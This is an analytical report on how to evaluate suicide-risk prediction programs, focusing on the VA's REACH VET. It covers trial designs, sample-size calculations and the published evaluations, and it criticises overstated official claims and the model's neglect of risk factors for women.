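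Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how treating flagged patients can lower a model's measured accuracy. They took a published model that uses medical records and altered its data as if clinicians had treated some flagged patients and the treatment had sometimes worked. The AUC dropped as treatment became more common and more effective, although the predictions had not changed. In a second set of simulations, the model's alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, and the measured PPV was about 65% too low.

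A health system that monitors only accuracy could therefore drop a model that is preventing suicide attempts. It could also keep a model that does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that uses a survival model to decide who gets radiotherapy. The center treats patients with slow-growing tumors, who are expected to live longer, and stops treating those with fast-growing tumors, who would have benefited more. The untreated patients die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model stays accurate even though using it shortens lives.

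Van Amsterdam and colleagues also worked out when a change in the AUC shows whether a model helped. If nobody received the treatment before, and clinicians now give it only to high-risk patients, a falling AUC means benefit and a rising AUC means harm. If everyone received it before, the reverse is true. These rules hold for a simplified model with a single yes-or-no risk factor. Suicide care fits neither case, because some flagged patients were already in treatment and others were not.

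The same team proved that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after clinicians start using it, using it has changed nothing. But a fall in accuracy does not prove that the care works, because the clinic may have started seeing different patients or coders may have changed how they record attempts.

Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the measured accuracy for the effect of the care. In the example, the care prevented 10 attempts among 1,000 flagged patients, which lowered the measured PPV by 1 percentage point. Adding that point back to the measured 2% gives the true PPV of 3%. But the correction requires an estimate of how many attempts the care prevented, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. They would estimate it from treatment records, which works only if the records contain everything that affects both who gets treated and who attempts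 suicide.

### Retraining on records that care has changed

Developers often retrain a model on recent records. Suppose patients like Ruth have a 4% risk without extra care, and the clinic's threshold for flagging patients is 3%. The model flags them, and the extra care halves their risk to 2%. After developers retrain the model on these records, it estimates their risk at 2% and stops flagging them. They lose the extra care, and their risk returns to 4%. After the next retraining, the model flags them again.

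*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that repeated retraining can make scores swing between two values in this way. The scores can also settle at a level that already reflects the care they prompt. For example, a score of 2.7% might prompt just enough care to bring the risk down to 2.7%. A clinician who took that figure as the patient's risk without extra care would underestimate the danger of withdrawing that care. Better methods of fitting the model do not necessarily help, and the model's actual performance can get worse even as those methods improve.

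Adding treatment to the model as an input does not reliably solve the problem. Clinicians tend to treat the patients they are most worried about, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) recommends leaving part of the population without scores and retraining the model only on that part. Patients like Ruth in this group would still show a 4% risk, so the model would keep flagging similar patients elsewhere. If patients are assigned to the group at random, it can also serve as a control group for measuring whether the flags help. However, some patients would go without flags for as long as the model is in use.

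### Study designs

Each of the designs below estimates the counterfactual from a different comparison.

| Design | What it compares | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized patients | Patients assigned by chance to the program or to usual care | The program does not change the care of the usual-care patients |
| Randomized clinics | Clinics assigned by chance to the program or to usual care | There are enough clinics for chance differences to even out |
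| Stepped-wedge trial | Clinics that have started with clinics still waiting, and each clinic with its own earlier months | Analysts can separate the program's effect from other changes over time |
| Difference-in-differences | The change in a group with the program and the change in a group without it | Both groups would have changed by the same amount without the program |
| Regression discontinuity | People just above the threshold for a flag and people just below it | Nothing else that affects the outcome changes abruptly at the threshold |

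#### Randomizing patients

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that records don't capture, so both regress to the mean by about the same amount. Researchers usually ask for consent first, which limits the trial to people willing to take part. Recruiters for the Camden trial found 1,442 eligible patients, and 809 (56%) agreed.

The outreach trial avoided this limit by randomizing patients before contacting them. Its protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, treats low participation as a finding about the program rather than a flaw in the trial. The researchers therefore compared everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they participated (intention-to-treat analysis).

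This approach can hide a benefit to the people who take part. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed the Camden data and found fewer readmissions within 30 and 90 days among patients who engaged more with the program. Some of the researchers worked for the organization that ran the program. The result depends on how well the researchers matched these patients with similar ones in the usual-care group, because people who engage may differ in other ways from those who don't. In the outreach trial, the people who declined the programs had the lowest risk of self-harm.

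#### Randomizing clinics

A therapist who gets flags for half of her patients may start asking all of them more questions, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Randomizing whole clinics avoids this, but it takes more patients. People at the same clinic share therapists, neighborhoods and coding habits, so each additional patient from that clinic adds less information. The number of patients needed is multiplied by:

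1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike patients in the same clinic are. With 500 patients per clinic, the trial needs about six times as many patients if ρ is 0.01, and about 1.5 times as many if ρ is 0.001.

#### Staggering the start

In a stepped-wedge trial, most of the months with the program come late in the study. If suicide attempts were falling everywhere, the program would look effective unless analysts adjusted for the date. Stumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the design is less rigorous than a trial in which each clinic stays in one group throughout, but they chose it because health system leaders did not want to delay the program longer than necessary.

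Researchers can also use the waiting time to detect regression to the mean. In the *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial of coordinated care for people with problems in several areas of life, participants wait two to eight months before care starts, so researchers can see how much they improve during that time.

#### Comparing changes

McCarthy and colleagues used difference-in-differences to evaluate the veterans' program. They counted deaths within six months from external causes other than suicide, such as accidents.

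| Risk score | 2014–15, before the program | 2017–18, during the program | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1%, flagged once the program began | 0.38% | 0.52% | +0.14 points |
| Next 0.2%, never in the program | 0.30% | 0.43% | +0.13 points |

These deaths rose between the two periods in the flagged group, but they rose almost as much among patients outside the program, so the program's estimated effect is only 0.01 points. Comparing the two periods for the flagged group alone would attribute the whole rise to the program.

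A difference-in-differences analysis is misleading if the two groups were already changing at different rates. McCarthy and colleagues checked the two years before patients entered the study and found different rates of change for most outcomes. One reason is that the outcomes of people with more extreme scores tend to move further back toward the average. In 2014 and 2015, with no program in place, psychiatric admissions fell by 0.72 per person in the top group and by 0.57 in the next one. The same analysis of those years would have shown an apparent program effect of about 0.15 fewer admissions per person. The researchers therefore also subtracted this earlier difference, in what they call a triple-differences design.

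#### Comparing people on either side of the threshold

Regression discontinuity suits algorithms because a computer calculates the score, so it is hard for a clinician or patient to move it across the threshold. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* distinguishes "sharp" designs, in which the threshold alone decides who gets the program, from "fuzzy" ones, in which it only changes the chance of getting it. Designs based on suicide risk flags would usually be fuzzy, because clinicians sometimes ignore flags and often help patients who have none.

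*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used the design to study a hospital alert that went to the care team when a patient's score reached 65. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes, so a patient could cross the threshold during the stay, and the researchers classified patients by their highest score. A monthly list of patients at high risk of suicide raises a similar problem, because a patient just below the threshold in May may be above it in June.

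The result applies only to people near the threshold. It can help a clinic decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, but it is little evidence of how the program affects people with the highest scores. There may also be too few people to study. In *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes*, researchers contacted the family doctor of anyone who scored 10 or more on a depression questionnaire, and only 52 people scored that high. Studying deaths would take far more people. If 5,000 veterans on each side of a threshold had a 0.2% risk of dying by suicide within six months, about 10 would die on each side. If the program halved the risk, about five would die on one side and 10 on the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

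### The ethics of a control group

Assigning someone to usual care after an algorithm has identified them as at high risk of suicide can look like knowingly withholding help. The objection is stronger once clinicians rely on the model. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding its results from randomly chosen patients could then put them at risk or unfairly reduce their care.

Ethics boards and the US Office for Human Research Protections discussed this question at length before the outreach trial. The researchers replied that patients in usual care would receive the same treatment as without the study, and that the trial had not created their risk. That is true, but it is a weaker answer for a trial of an algorithm, because a risk score calculated from records may be information the patient's clinician does not have.

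Limited staff is a better reason for a control group. If a clinic flags 1,000 people and has the staff to help 500, the other 500 will go without the program whether or not there is a trial. Choosing the 500 by lottery gives everyone an equal chance and lets the clinic test whether the program works. The clinic could instead help the 500 with the highest risk scores, but they are not always the people who benefit most.

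The benefit is also often uncertain. The skills training in the outreach trial drew on a proven therapy but unexpectedly increased self-harm. The VA also had an unexpected result with STORM, a system that predicts overdose and suicide risk among patients prescribed opioids. A randomized trial tested a requirement that teams of clinicians review the care of high-risk patients. *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that the reviews increased the odds of death among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. The odds of death fell among the trial's patients as a whole. Both effects would have been much harder to detect if the VA had introduced the reviews everywhere on the same day.

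Staggered starts partly address the objection, since every clinic eventually gets the program. They are easiest to defend when a health system cannot train all its clinics at once, because some would have to wait anyway. But people can die while their clinic is waiting, and if the program turns out to be harmful, a stepped-wedge trial will have exposed every clinic to it.

The objection to withholding care is strongest when good evidence already supports that care, such as safety plans with follow-up calls for people who have recently attempted suicide. Researchers can then offer the care to everyone known to be at risk and randomize only whether clinicians see the algorithm's flag. This design also answers the narrower question of what the algorithm adds.

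Researchers still need to watch for harm in trials with control groups. In most trials, they review each suicide attempt to decide whether the treatment might have caused it. The outreach trial's designers expected several hundred attempts and argued that reviewing a single case could not show whether the outreach had caused it. They planned instead to compare attempt rates between the groups three times a year.

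### How many people a study needs

Suicide is so rare, even among flagged people, that a study needs a very large number of them to detect a modest benefit. A common rule of thumb for a randomized trial is:

n per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (p × r)²

Here p is the share of people who have the event without the program, and r is the relative reduction the study should be able to detect. The term p × (1 − p) reflects how much results vary by chance, and p × r is the difference between the groups. The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives the study 80% power at the usual 5% significance level.

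Among veterans flagged by REACH VET, 0.28% died by suicide within six months. To detect a 10% reduction, a trial would need:

16 × 0.0028 × 0.9972 ÷ 0.00028² ≈ 570,000 people per group

For suicide attempts at a rate of 3%, it would need:

16 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.003² ≈ 52,000 people per group

When events are rare, the formula implies that the comparison group needs about 1,600 deaths or attempts to detect a 10% reduction, regardless of the group's size. The VA's list added 40,816 people in the 22 months that McCarthy and colleagues studied. We calculate that, at that rate, enrolling both groups for a trial that measures deaths would take about 51 years.

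#### The veterans' studies

McCarthy and colleagues used a version of the same rule, called Lehr's equation, to estimate that they would need at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% reduction in suicide deaths within six months. They had about 150,000. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) estimated in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over 12 months.

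A longer follow-up should reduce the number of people needed, because more people die in 12 months than in six. The later estimate is more than three times as high, so the two estimates must rest on different assumptions, such as the death rate, the groups being compared, or whether the total covers one group or all of them. By our formula, 430,598 people per group would be enough if 0.37% of patients died by suicide, which is higher than the 0.28% observed.

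Both studies also used difference-in-differences to analyze deaths. This method needs more people than a randomized trial because chance affects four groups instead of two. We calculate that if all four groups had a death rate of 0.28%, a study would need about 4.6 million people in total to rule out a 10% reduction in deaths, compared with 1.14 million for a randomized trial. The veterans' studies were far too small to do this.

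Stumbo and colleagues assume that 0.6% of patients will attempt suicide within 90 days and expect more than 80% power to detect an absolute difference of 1.5%. A rate of 0.6% cannot fall by 1.5 percentage points, so this estimate does not show the smallest reduction their trial could detect. Using our formula, we estimate that this would be a relative reduction of about 12% if the trial's 395,000 patients were split evenly and clinics did not differ. Differences between clinics would make it larger.

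#### Larger effects

| Reduction to detect | People per group, 0.28% death rate | People per group, 3% attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 570,000 | 52,000 |
| 25% | 91,000 | 8,300 |
| 50% | 23,000 | 2,100 |

A trial needs only a quarter as many people to detect an effect twice as large. The outreach trial's planned size was 6,500 people per group, enough to detect a 25% reduction in attempts. Its designers chose 25% because health system leaders had told them they were unlikely to adopt an outreach program with a smaller effect.

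Trials of intensive therapy for people at very high risk can be much smaller. *Telehealth Brief Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Suicide Prevention* describes a trial planned for 82 people in total, assuming that 40% of the comparison group would attempt suicide and that therapy would halve that rate. If therapy reduced attempts by only 17%, the trial would need about 830 people per group by our formula, so a small trial depends on the effect being large.

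The protocol for *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* uses the number of suicides in a Dutch province as its main outcome. The province had 365 in 2017, and the study's designers calculated that they needed at least 184 a year to detect a 20% reduction. An algorithm that flags only 2% of the people who die by suicide could not achieve that reduction, even if care saved everyone it flagged.

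#### Pooling trials

Researchers can combine the results of several trials if the programs and outcomes are similar enough. The outreach trial had about 6,200 people per group, so eight or nine trials of its size would be enough to detect a 10% reduction in attempts. We calculate that detecting the same reduction in deaths would take more than 100 such trials, because it requires about 1,600 deaths per group and the outreach trial recorded 45 across three groups, or about 15 per group.

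Pooling also works only if trials record and report deaths. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a systematic review, found only one study that reported suicide deaths, and nobody in either group had died by suicide. Trials too small to detect an effect on deaths on their own could still contribute to a pooled result if researchers looked up every participant in national death records.

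#### Combining outcomes

A study needs fewer people if it counts suicide attempts as well as deaths, and some researchers also count attempts that the person abandoned or someone else interrupted.

*Group-Based Suicide Safety Planning and Skills Training for Veterans*, a trial of about 200 people, did this. In the therapy group, 21.8% had such an event or an actual attempt, compared with 27.4% in usual care. This difference could easily be due to chance (hazard ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.28). For actual attempts alone, the difference was about twice as large, 14.9% versus 26.4% (hazard ratio 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.92).

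The broader measure added seven people to the therapy group's count and one to the comparison group's. The therapy may have helped some people stop before they harmed themselves, in which case the broader measure wrongly counted them as treatment failures. But the researchers had not planned to analyze actual attempts separately, and with so few events the difference may also be due to chance. One person in each group died by suicide.

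## The US veterans' program REACH VET

REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) has run throughout the VA since early 2017. The VA describes it as the first program in which a health system used a suicide prediction model to guide care. By September 2025, it had flagged more than 130,000 veterans. VA researchers have published two evaluations of its effects, in 2021 and 2025.

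Scientists at the VA and the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) began work on the model in 2013. Their first version used 381 variables from patients' records. Ronald Kessler then helped cut the number to 61 with a penalized regression, a method that drops variables that add little. He says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that adding variables improves predictions up to a point and then makes them worse. The 61 variables include past suicide attempts, diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder, certain prescriptions and recent emergency visits.

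### From the monthly score to the phone call

Each month, VA software scores every patient who has used VA care in the past two years and lists the 0.1% with the highest scores at each medical facility. Because each facility has its own cutoff, a veteran listed at one might not be listed at another where more patients have high scores. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, looked at seven facilities, whose lists for June 2021 each had 16 to 46 names (*Veteran Suicide*, 2022).

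VA guidance sets out what happens next:

1. A REACH VET coordinator at the facility opens the list, chooses a clinician for each veteran and notifies that clinician, all within a week. Veterans already in mental health care get their own mental health clinician.
2. Over the following week, the clinician reviews the veteran's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments or a specialist the veteran has never seen.
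3. The clinician contacts the veteran, explains that their statistical risk is higher and discusses additional care.
4. The clinician records all this in a standard note, which lets the VA track whether staff have completed the steps.

Clinicians have no script for the calls. Matthew Miller, the VA's executive director for suicide prevention, told Government Executive that they typically explain the elevated risk, offer resources and ask what the veteran thinks would help. None of the required steps is a treatment. A clinician might write a safety plan with the veteran, call more often or do neither.

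Staff completed few of these steps at first. The table combines figures from McCarthy's slides with our calculation of the share of flagged veterans whom staff reached.

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
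| Clinician tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Share of those attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Flagged veterans reached (our calculation) | 32% | 61% | 88% |

These are process measures, and the last row counts contacts regardless of what care followed. They also show that the program was still not reaching many of the people it flagged during the period covered by the first evaluation, March 2017 to December 2018. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to contact veterans who did not respond.

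### Who is on the list

Most of the names on each month's list have appeared on earlier lists. From February 2017 to June 2021, the model flagged 98,814 different veterans a total of 351,234 times, so 72% of the flags were repeats. It flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. By our calculation, a typical list had about 6,600 names, of which fewer than 1,900 were new. Clinicians decide whether to contact a veteran again after a repeat flag.

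VA clinicians can also mark a patient's record as high-risk. GAO found that 76% of the veterans on the REACH VET lists had no such mark when the model first flagged them, and treated this as evidence that the model finds people whom other methods miss. But officials at all seven facilities told GAO that most of the flagged veterans were already in care and known to staff. These findings are compatible because a veteran can see a psychiatrist every week without having a high-risk mark. The VA's unpublished evaluations suggested that the model may mainly identify veterans who already receive its highest levels of mental health care.

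One official told GAO that newly diagnosed cancer patients were an example of people the program helps more. The model had flagged them because they were often in hospital, although they had no contact with mental health staff.

### The 2021 evaluation

McCarthy and colleagues compared four groups totaling 173,313 people. The first was the 40,816 veterans flagged in the program's first 22 months. The second was the 48,779 veterans from the same months who ranked in the next 0.2% by risk score, just below the cutoff. The researchers formed the other two groups by applying the algorithm to records from March 2014 to December 2015 and selecting the same two risk tiers (36,604 and 47,114 people). About 93% of the people were men, and the average age was 51. The researchers counted every flagged veteran as part of the program, whether or not anyone had reached them.

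#### Recorded suicide attempts

For each person, the researchers checked whether VA staff had reported a suicide attempt in the six months before the flag (or the equivalent date) and in the six months after it. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people with a reported attempt.

| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18, with the program | −10 | −4 | −6 |
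| 2014–15, before the program | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Triple difference | | | −2 |

Attempts fell in all four groups, mostly because of regression to the mean. Even without the program, they fell 4 points more in the top tier than in the next tier. With the program, they fell 6 points more, so the triple-difference estimate of the program's effect is a 2-point reduction (95% confidence interval 2 to 3). After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues estimated a reduction of 5 points (3 to 6), the figure that most accounts of the program repeat.

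The reported 5% reduction in the probability of a documented attempt is easy to misread. If 20% of flagged veterans would otherwise have had an attempt on record, a reduction of 5 percentage points would leave 15%, or a quarter fewer, while a relative reduction of 5% would leave 19%.

The article does not explain why adjustment more than doubles the estimate. Age and sex are unlikely reasons because they barely change, if at all, between the periods before and after a person is flagged, and the flagged groups in the two periods were similar (average age 49.8 and 49.4, with 93% and 94% men). The difference more likely comes from the type of statistical model, which estimated the effect on a different scale and then converted it to percentage points. The 2-point figure is safer to use because it follows directly from the published averages.

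A person's change can only be −1 (an attempt before the flag but not after), +1 (after but not before) or 0, so we calculated the share of people in each category from the mean and standard deviation of these changes. The shares also give a clue to where the effect comes from, though rounding in the published figures could put each of them off by about half a percentage point.

| | Attempt only before | Attempt only after |
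|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1%, with the program | 12% | 2% |
| Top 0.1%, before the program | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Next 0.2%, with the program | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Next 0.2%, before the program | 4% | 1% |

New attempts after the flag fell by about half a point in both tiers, so they contribute little to the program's estimated effect. Most of that effect seems to come from the larger share of flagged veterans who had an attempt on record before the flag and none after. The program may have kept these veterans from making another attempt. But more of the veterans flagged in 2017 and 2018 may have had a recent attempt on record to begin with, perhaps because staff had become better at reporting attempts. Many of them would have had no further attempt on record even without a phone call.

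McCarthy and colleagues tested whether the triple difference was zero in the two years before people entered the study, as it should have been before the program could have had any effect. It was small but significantly different from zero for attempts and most other outcomes. A small existing trend could account for much of a 2-point effect.

The comparison group also left out anyone who moved into the top 0.1% within the next six months. Because the model uses recent attempts, this probably excluded some people who had attempted suicide, which makes the group look safer than it was. This happened in both periods, so it distorts the result only if it happened more in one of them.

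#### Visits, admissions and safety plans

The other results, adjusted for age and sex, show how much more care the flagged veterans received in the six months after the flag.

| Outcome | Effect of the program (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments per person | +0.31 (0.06 to 0.55) |
| Share of scheduled appointments missed | −1 point (−2 to −1) |
| Outpatient mental health visits per person | +0.72 (−0.43 to 1.87) |
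| Psychiatric admissions per person | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.05) |
| Days with an emergency visit per person | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) |
| New safety plan, among people without one in the past two years | +7.7 points (5.6 to 9.7) |

For every 100 veterans flagged, the program added about 31 completed appointments and prevented eight psychiatric admissions and three days with an emergency visit. Admissions fell by 77 per 100 flagged veterans, but most of that drop would have happened without the program.

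As with attempts, the adjusted and unadjusted results for safety plans differ. Among flagged veterans without a recent plan, 16.8% got one within six months, compared with 12.8% of similar veterans before the program. After subtracting the small change in the next tier, the unadjusted effect is 3.6 percentage points, less than half the adjusted figure. About five in six flagged veterans without a recent plan still had none six months later.

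#### Deaths

The researchers had causes of death only for people who entered the study by June 2018. The table shows suicides within six months.

| | People | Died by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1%, with the program | 30,288 | 84 (0.28%) |
| Next 0.2%, with the program | 38,515 | 60 (0.16%) |
| Top 0.1%, before the program | 36,602 | 92 (0.25%) |
| Next 0.2%, before the program | 47,110 | 86 (0.18%) |

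The suicide rate rose slightly in the top tier and fell slightly in the next one. Of the 30,288 flagged veterans, 84 died by suicide. We calculate that about 68 would have died, 16 fewer, if the top tier had followed the same trend as the next tier. The difference was 0.05 percentage points, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.15, or between 12 fewer deaths and 45 more in this group, so it is not evidence that the program caused deaths. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference (0.07 points, −0.06 to 0.19). Deaths from all causes did not change measurably either.

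### The 2025 follow-up

Dent and colleagues repeated the analysis of deaths with more people and a longer follow-up. They added veterans flagged up to June 2021, by which time staff were completing nearly all the required steps, and used death records through the end of 2021. The study has 266,246 observations.

They divided the suicide rate in the top 0.1% by the rate in the next 0.2%, first for 2014–15 and then for the program years. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives the program's estimated effect. A result below 1 would mean that the program had narrowed the gap.

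| Time since flag | Suicides in the study | Top 0.1% vs. next 0.2%, before the program | Top 0.1% vs. next 0.2%, with the program | Effect of the program (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) |
| 24 months | 904 | 1.58 | 1.46 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |

None of the three results shows a significant effect on suicide in either direction, and all three intervals include a small reduction, no effect and a small increase. The intervals make a reduction of more than 17% unlikely at six months and a reduction of more than 6% unlikely at 12 months, but both allow an increase of about two-thirds. At 24 months, the interval allows a reduction of up to 32%.

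The estimate falls from 1.25 at 12 months to 0.92 at 24, but chance could easily produce a change this large, so it doesn't show that the program starts working in its second year. The 24-month analysis also has only 178,048 observations, probably because veterans flagged after 2019 had not yet been followed for two years, so it covers a different group of people.

The intervals for deaths from all causes are much narrower (1.03 at 24 months, 0.95 to 1.12) and make a reduction of more than about 5% unlikely. But suicides were only 904 of the 13,686 deaths within 24 months, so even a large fall in suicides would barely change the all-cause result.

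The intervals reflect only uncertainty due to chance, and Dent and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have fully accounted for changes in the groups' underlying risk.

### Why attempts might fall when deaths do not

Based on the two evaluations, REACH VET seems to reduce recorded suicide attempts but has no detectable effect on deaths. Researchers and critics have several explanations, which could all be partly right.

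#### Too few deaths to tell

Both studies were several times too small to detect a 10% reduction in suicides, so they could have missed a small effect. But low power is a poor explanation for not detecting a reduction if the program's effect on attempts is as large as reported. Suppose the program prevented the same share of fatal attempts as of nonfatal ones. A 5-point fall in the share of veterans with an attempt could then fit the six-month limit of a 17% reduction in suicides only if at least 29% of flagged veterans would have had a recorded attempt within six months without the program.

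That is implausibly high. Harris and colleagues found that 5.2% of flagged patients attempted suicide or died by suicide within 30 days. Even if their risk never declined and nobody made attempts in more than one month, this would come to 31% over six months. A 2-point fall would require only 12%, which is much more plausible. Low power can therefore explain why the result for deaths differs from the smaller estimate of the effect on attempts, but probably not why it differs from the larger one.

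#### Changes in recording

McCarthy and colleagues argue that detection bias may have hidden part of the reduction in attempts. This is reasonable for attempts after the flag. But if staff also became better at recording attempts that happened before the flag, the bias would exaggerate the reduction by making the fall from before to after look steeper. The shares we calculated above are consistent with that. There was no reduction in deaths, which are much less open to this bias.

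#### Different people

People who die by suicide tend to be older and in poorer physical health than those who survive an attempt, and they are more often male. Dent and colleagues therefore suggest that the program may be less effective for some groups, such as men.

Sex alone cannot explain the results, because 93% of flagged veterans were men. Even if the program had prevented an attempt by one in five flagged women, the effect on the whole group would be only about 1.4 percentage points, so much of any real benefit must have been among men. The difference between veterans with and without a recent attempt is a more promising explanation. If the program mainly prevents repeat attempts, which is consistent with our calculations, it would do little for the many veterans who die by suicide with no earlier attempt on record. Researchers could test this by comparing the program's effect on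 deaths in the two groups, although each group would have few deaths.

#### A weak response

The program may not have changed care enough. On average, flagged veterans completed about a third of an appointment more over six months, and their mental health visits did not rise significantly. Many were already getting intensive treatment, and most flags were repeats that did not require a call.

By a rough calculation, the expected benefit was small. In December 2018, staff reached 61% of flagged veterans. If contact reduced their risk of suicide by 17%, the figure Ross and colleagues took from trials of follow-up contact, suicides among all flagged veterans would fall by about 10%. That would be about eight fewer deaths among the 30,288 veterans in the 2021 analysis. The true number could be lower, because the outreach trial by Simon and colleagues found no benefit from care management.

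Of the four explanations, the weak response to flags has the most direct evidence, and it suggests improving what happens after a veteran is flagged. VA officials told GAO that they had proposed a pilot that would combine the risk score with signs that a veteran was drifting away from treatment, so that staff could concentrate on veterans who had both a high score and these signs. Kessler would change which veterans the program flags. He told Government Executive that a model applied only to recently hospitalized veterans would find three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same money and effort. He estimates that the current list contains 2% to 3% of VA suicides, so the alternative would cover roughly 6% to 9%.

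### How officials describe the results

NIMH scientists helped develop the model, and one of them co-wrote the 2021 evaluation. NIMH announced the findings under the headline *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*. Its article reports "a 5% reduction in documented suicide attempts," which most readers would take as a relative reduction. It also states that the study found no difference in suicide or all-cause mortality and that the researchers lacked cause-of-death data for some patients. Readers who finish the article have the main facts, but the headline gives a different impression.

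GAO described the same study as positive overall. It listed completed appointments, new safety plans and fewer documented attempts among the benefits. Its discussion of these benefits mentions suicide deaths only in a footnote, which lists them among the outcomes studied but does not give the result. But GAO also reported the repeat flags and the doubts of facility staff, which do more to explain the lack of effect on deaths than either evaluation does.

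Claims before Congress have been stronger. In May 2024, Carolyn Clancy, a senior VA health official, called the program a "game changer" at a hearing. At another hearing in September 2025, two months after Dent and colleagues published their results, the chairman of a House subcommittee called the program's results "promising." Charles Worthington, the VA's chief AI officer, testified there that it had identified over 130,000 veterans, "improving outpatient care and reducing suicide attempts" (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Worthington's summary matches the 2021 study, except that it treats an association as a cause. His opening statement did not mention that neither evaluation had found fewer deaths.

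David Shulkin, who led the VA when the program began, went further, telling Government Executive that research had since shown the program "saving veterans lives." Neither evaluation supports this. He also recalled clinicians' stories of veterans who were amazed that someone had called at the worst time in their lives. Such stories are good evidence that the model finds people in distress and that some of them welcome the call, but they cannot show what would have happened without the call.

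Congress has continued to support the approach. The funding law for fiscal year 2026 encourages the VA to use predictive modeling for suicide prevention and provides $698 million for all of the VA's suicide prevention programs, according to the Military.com article *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*.

National suicide totals don't help in judging the program. A VA official told lawmakers in April 2025 that the number of veteran suicides had hardly changed since 2008, although annual spending on prevention had risen from $4.4 million to $522 million. Kime later reported that suicides had fallen for a second year in 2024. REACH VET could account for little of either trend, because about half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had used neither VA health care nor VA benefits, and only about 2% of VA patients who die by suicide are on the program's list in the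 month of their death.

### Women and the first model

In March 2024 the nonprofit Disabled American Veterans criticized the model for using male veterans as its baseline. The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, then obtained the list of 61 variables and published its findings in *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (The Markup, 2024). The model raised the scores of veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male," but no variable raised the scores of a group of women. It also counted being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mainly affect women.

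The model also left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell their VA clinician that they have experienced military sexual trauma. The suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% from 2020 to 2021, about four times the increase among male veterans.

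Miller replied that the VA had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables and dropped it because it was not among the strongest predictors. Divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women. A VA spokesperson said in Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) that the program prioritizes the people at highest risk, whoever they are, though being male raises the score. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans objected that many people never report sexual trauma, so its statistical link to suicide may look weak because the records are incomplete.

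The VA's defense is partly right. Men die by suicide at a higher rate than women, so a model that predicts deaths accurately will flag more men. But most of the deaths in the model's training data were men's, so the method that chose the variables would favor those that predict suicide in men. A variable could add almost nothing to the model's overall accuracy and still be the best available predictor of suicide in women.

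Women were 7.0% of the veterans flagged in 2017 and 2018, but this figure cannot settle the dispute. A fairer test would compare how often the model had flagged women who died by suicide with how often it had flagged men who did, or compare the death rates of flagged women and flagged men. The VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged.

The evaluations also do not show whether the program helped women. Both adjusted for sex, but neither gives separate results for women, and there were too few women to study deaths. Of the 40,816 veterans flagged in the 2021 study, 2,852 were women. At the average rate for the whole group, we calculate that about eight of them would have died by suicide within six months.

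### REACH VET 2.0

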